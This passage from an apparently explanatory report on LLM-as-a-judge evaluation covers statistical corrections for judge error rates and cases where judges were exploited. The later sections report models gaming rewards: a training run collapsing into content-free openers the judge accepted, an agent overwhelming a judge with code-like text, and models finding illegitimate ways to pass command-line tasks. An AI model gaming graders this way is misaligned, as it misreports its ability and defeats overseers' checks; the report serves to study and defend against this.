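The formula fails because q₀ was measured on ordinary wrong answers in the calibration set. GPT-4o rejected 98.8% of these but only 4.2% of restated questions. An operator could calibrate with restated questions instead, and q₀ + q₁ − 1 would then be 0.02. The formula would give 40% in theory, but because it divides by 0.02, an error of one point in the raw score would become an error of 50 points in the corrected score.

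The rates are much closer after both gradings, with GPT-4o denying credit to 99.3% of wrong answers and 99.7% of restated questions. A correction calibrated on honest answers then gives 40% for the honest system and 39.8% for the restating one. The second grading makes the judge treat both kinds of failure almost alike, which no calibration on honest answers could do. An operator should detect attacks first and then correct the remaining scores, using error rates measured for the two gradings together.

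### When error rates differ between systems

The correction works even when the test set has a different share of correct answers from the calibration set, but it assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same in both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by the common practice of using one judge and one prompt throughout. But some systems' answers may be harder to grade than others', even with the same judge and prompt.

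Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens then. He summarises a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. (For GPT-4o on the honest answers in the standard evaluation, J is 0.97.)

His case study compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

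| Estimate of the gap | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both systems | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

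Gemma was slightly better than Qwen on biology, but the raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction, which uses one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma further behind, and the interval around the corrected difference excluded the true value. One set of rates could not describe both models, because J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

A shared correction applies the same linear function to every score, so it multiplies the gap between two systems by 1/J and can't change their order as long as J is positive. Dividing the raw gap of −0.127 by Qwen's J of 0.382 gives the corrected gap of −0.33. If different error rates have already put two systems in the wrong order, a shared correction makes the wrong result look more decisive.

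If the judge raises more false alarms on full-sentence answers, system A from the earlier example still trails system B after both scores are corrected with the same error rates. To correct the ranking, the operator needs separate error rates for A and B, and enough labelled answers from each system to estimate them.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

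estimate = mean human grade + λ × (judge's mean on the test set − judge's mean on the labelled set).

The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels instead of dividing by a number near zero. This method did best in Fiedler's comparisons, but it still overstated Gemma's lead on biology about threefold. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that methods of this type become biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test set. Labelling a random sample of each system's own answers avoids that problem.

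Fiedler recommends reporting q₀, q₁ and J, along with the difference in J between any two systems that share a calibration set, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against a shared correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In the mathematics column, the interval included zero and the shared correction still produced a false gap. A benchmark that uses counterfactual evaluation should also report how many of each system's answers it flagged and how it scored them.

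### Cases from contests and training

The discussion so far has covered what would happen if a system exploited the judge. People and models have already exploited judges, though none of the cases below involved restating a question.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a contest in 2024–25 in which entrants wrote essays meant to make several judge models disagree. The contest showed that people will look for weaknesses in the judges when there is something to win, but it isn't evidence of cheating, because exploiting those weaknesses was the stated task.

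The clearest accidental case came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers questions and a judge compares each answer with a reference. Accepted answers earn a reward, which makes similar answers more likely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct.

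Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such replies, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of problems.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance for any reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o and o1 accepted content-free replies, such as a colon, far less often than restated questions. On GSM8K, which both experiments used, o1 accepted 17.6% of the content-free replies on average and 99 of 100 restated questions. This may be because a restated question looks more like a relevant answer than a colon does, but the experiments also used different prompts.

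Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It cut acceptance from 51.4% to 5.3% on one dataset but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

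Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by training two new judges. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The smaller judge accepted the ten replies 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9% of the time in any combination. It still agreed with people on ordinary answers (κ = 0.90), so the training hadn't simply made it stricter.

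The repair held up fairly well in a later test. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for other short replies that mislead judges. At least one of these got past the repaired judge on 2% to 10% of problems, but none did when it followed a full wrong solution. Judges in current training systems still make the same kind of mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), three versions of a judging system accepted between 11.5% and 15.1% of 250 constructed replies that contained no final answer.

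A similar exploit appeared in work on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent in training learned to put increasingly complicated code-like text into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass actions it should have failed. A rule that only looked for empty replies would not have caught this text, because it was full of content. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit.

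### How often it happens

These cases show that models can find a judge's weaknesses without an attacker's help, but not how often this happens on benchmarks. Researchers write up training runs that collapse, and few would write up a run in which nothing happened. Training also reinforces whatever earns reward over thousands of attempts, whereas a system tested once on a benchmark gets no such feedback.

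Repeated training runs show how often training collapses, at least in one setting. With an unprotected judge, Li, Wu and Liu saw 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapse into false passes. No run with a hardened judge did. Li, Wu and Liu warn against treating the rate at which a judge accepts planted replies as the chance that a model will produce them.

Audits that invite cheating have the same limit, because they measure how many tasks someone could exploit rather than how many past scores came from exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, when asked to find illegitimate ways to pass, succeeded on 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks, or 22%.

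The missing rate can't be calculated from the verdicts alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues formally that a complete record of prompts, replies and verdicts from training doesn't show which accepted replies are correct, because different assignments of correctness fit the same record. Better evidence has to come from outside that record, such as the panel of stronger judges used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply while the panel's rose much less. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, its scores and the panel's moved together.

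Counterfactual evaluation also adds outside evidence, but flags give only a rough estimate of how common attacks are. If r is the share of all submissions that the judge flags, the estimated share of attacks is

π = (r − f) / (d − f),

which is the correction formula again, with flags in place of accepted answers. The 268 flags among 10,000 submissions give 1%, as they should. But the experiment estimated GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from only 21 flags in 1,200 honest answers, and the true rate could lie anywhere between about 1.2% and 2.7%. At 1.2%, the same 268 flags would imply that about 1.6% of submissions were attacks. At 2.7%, honest answers alone would account for all of them.

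An operator can't tell from a total of 268 flags whether anybody cheated, but can find out by reading the flagged answers. Reading a random sample of accepted answers would also catch attacks that the judge missed. If a sample of 300 contained no attacks, then attacks would probably make up less than 1% of all accepted answers.
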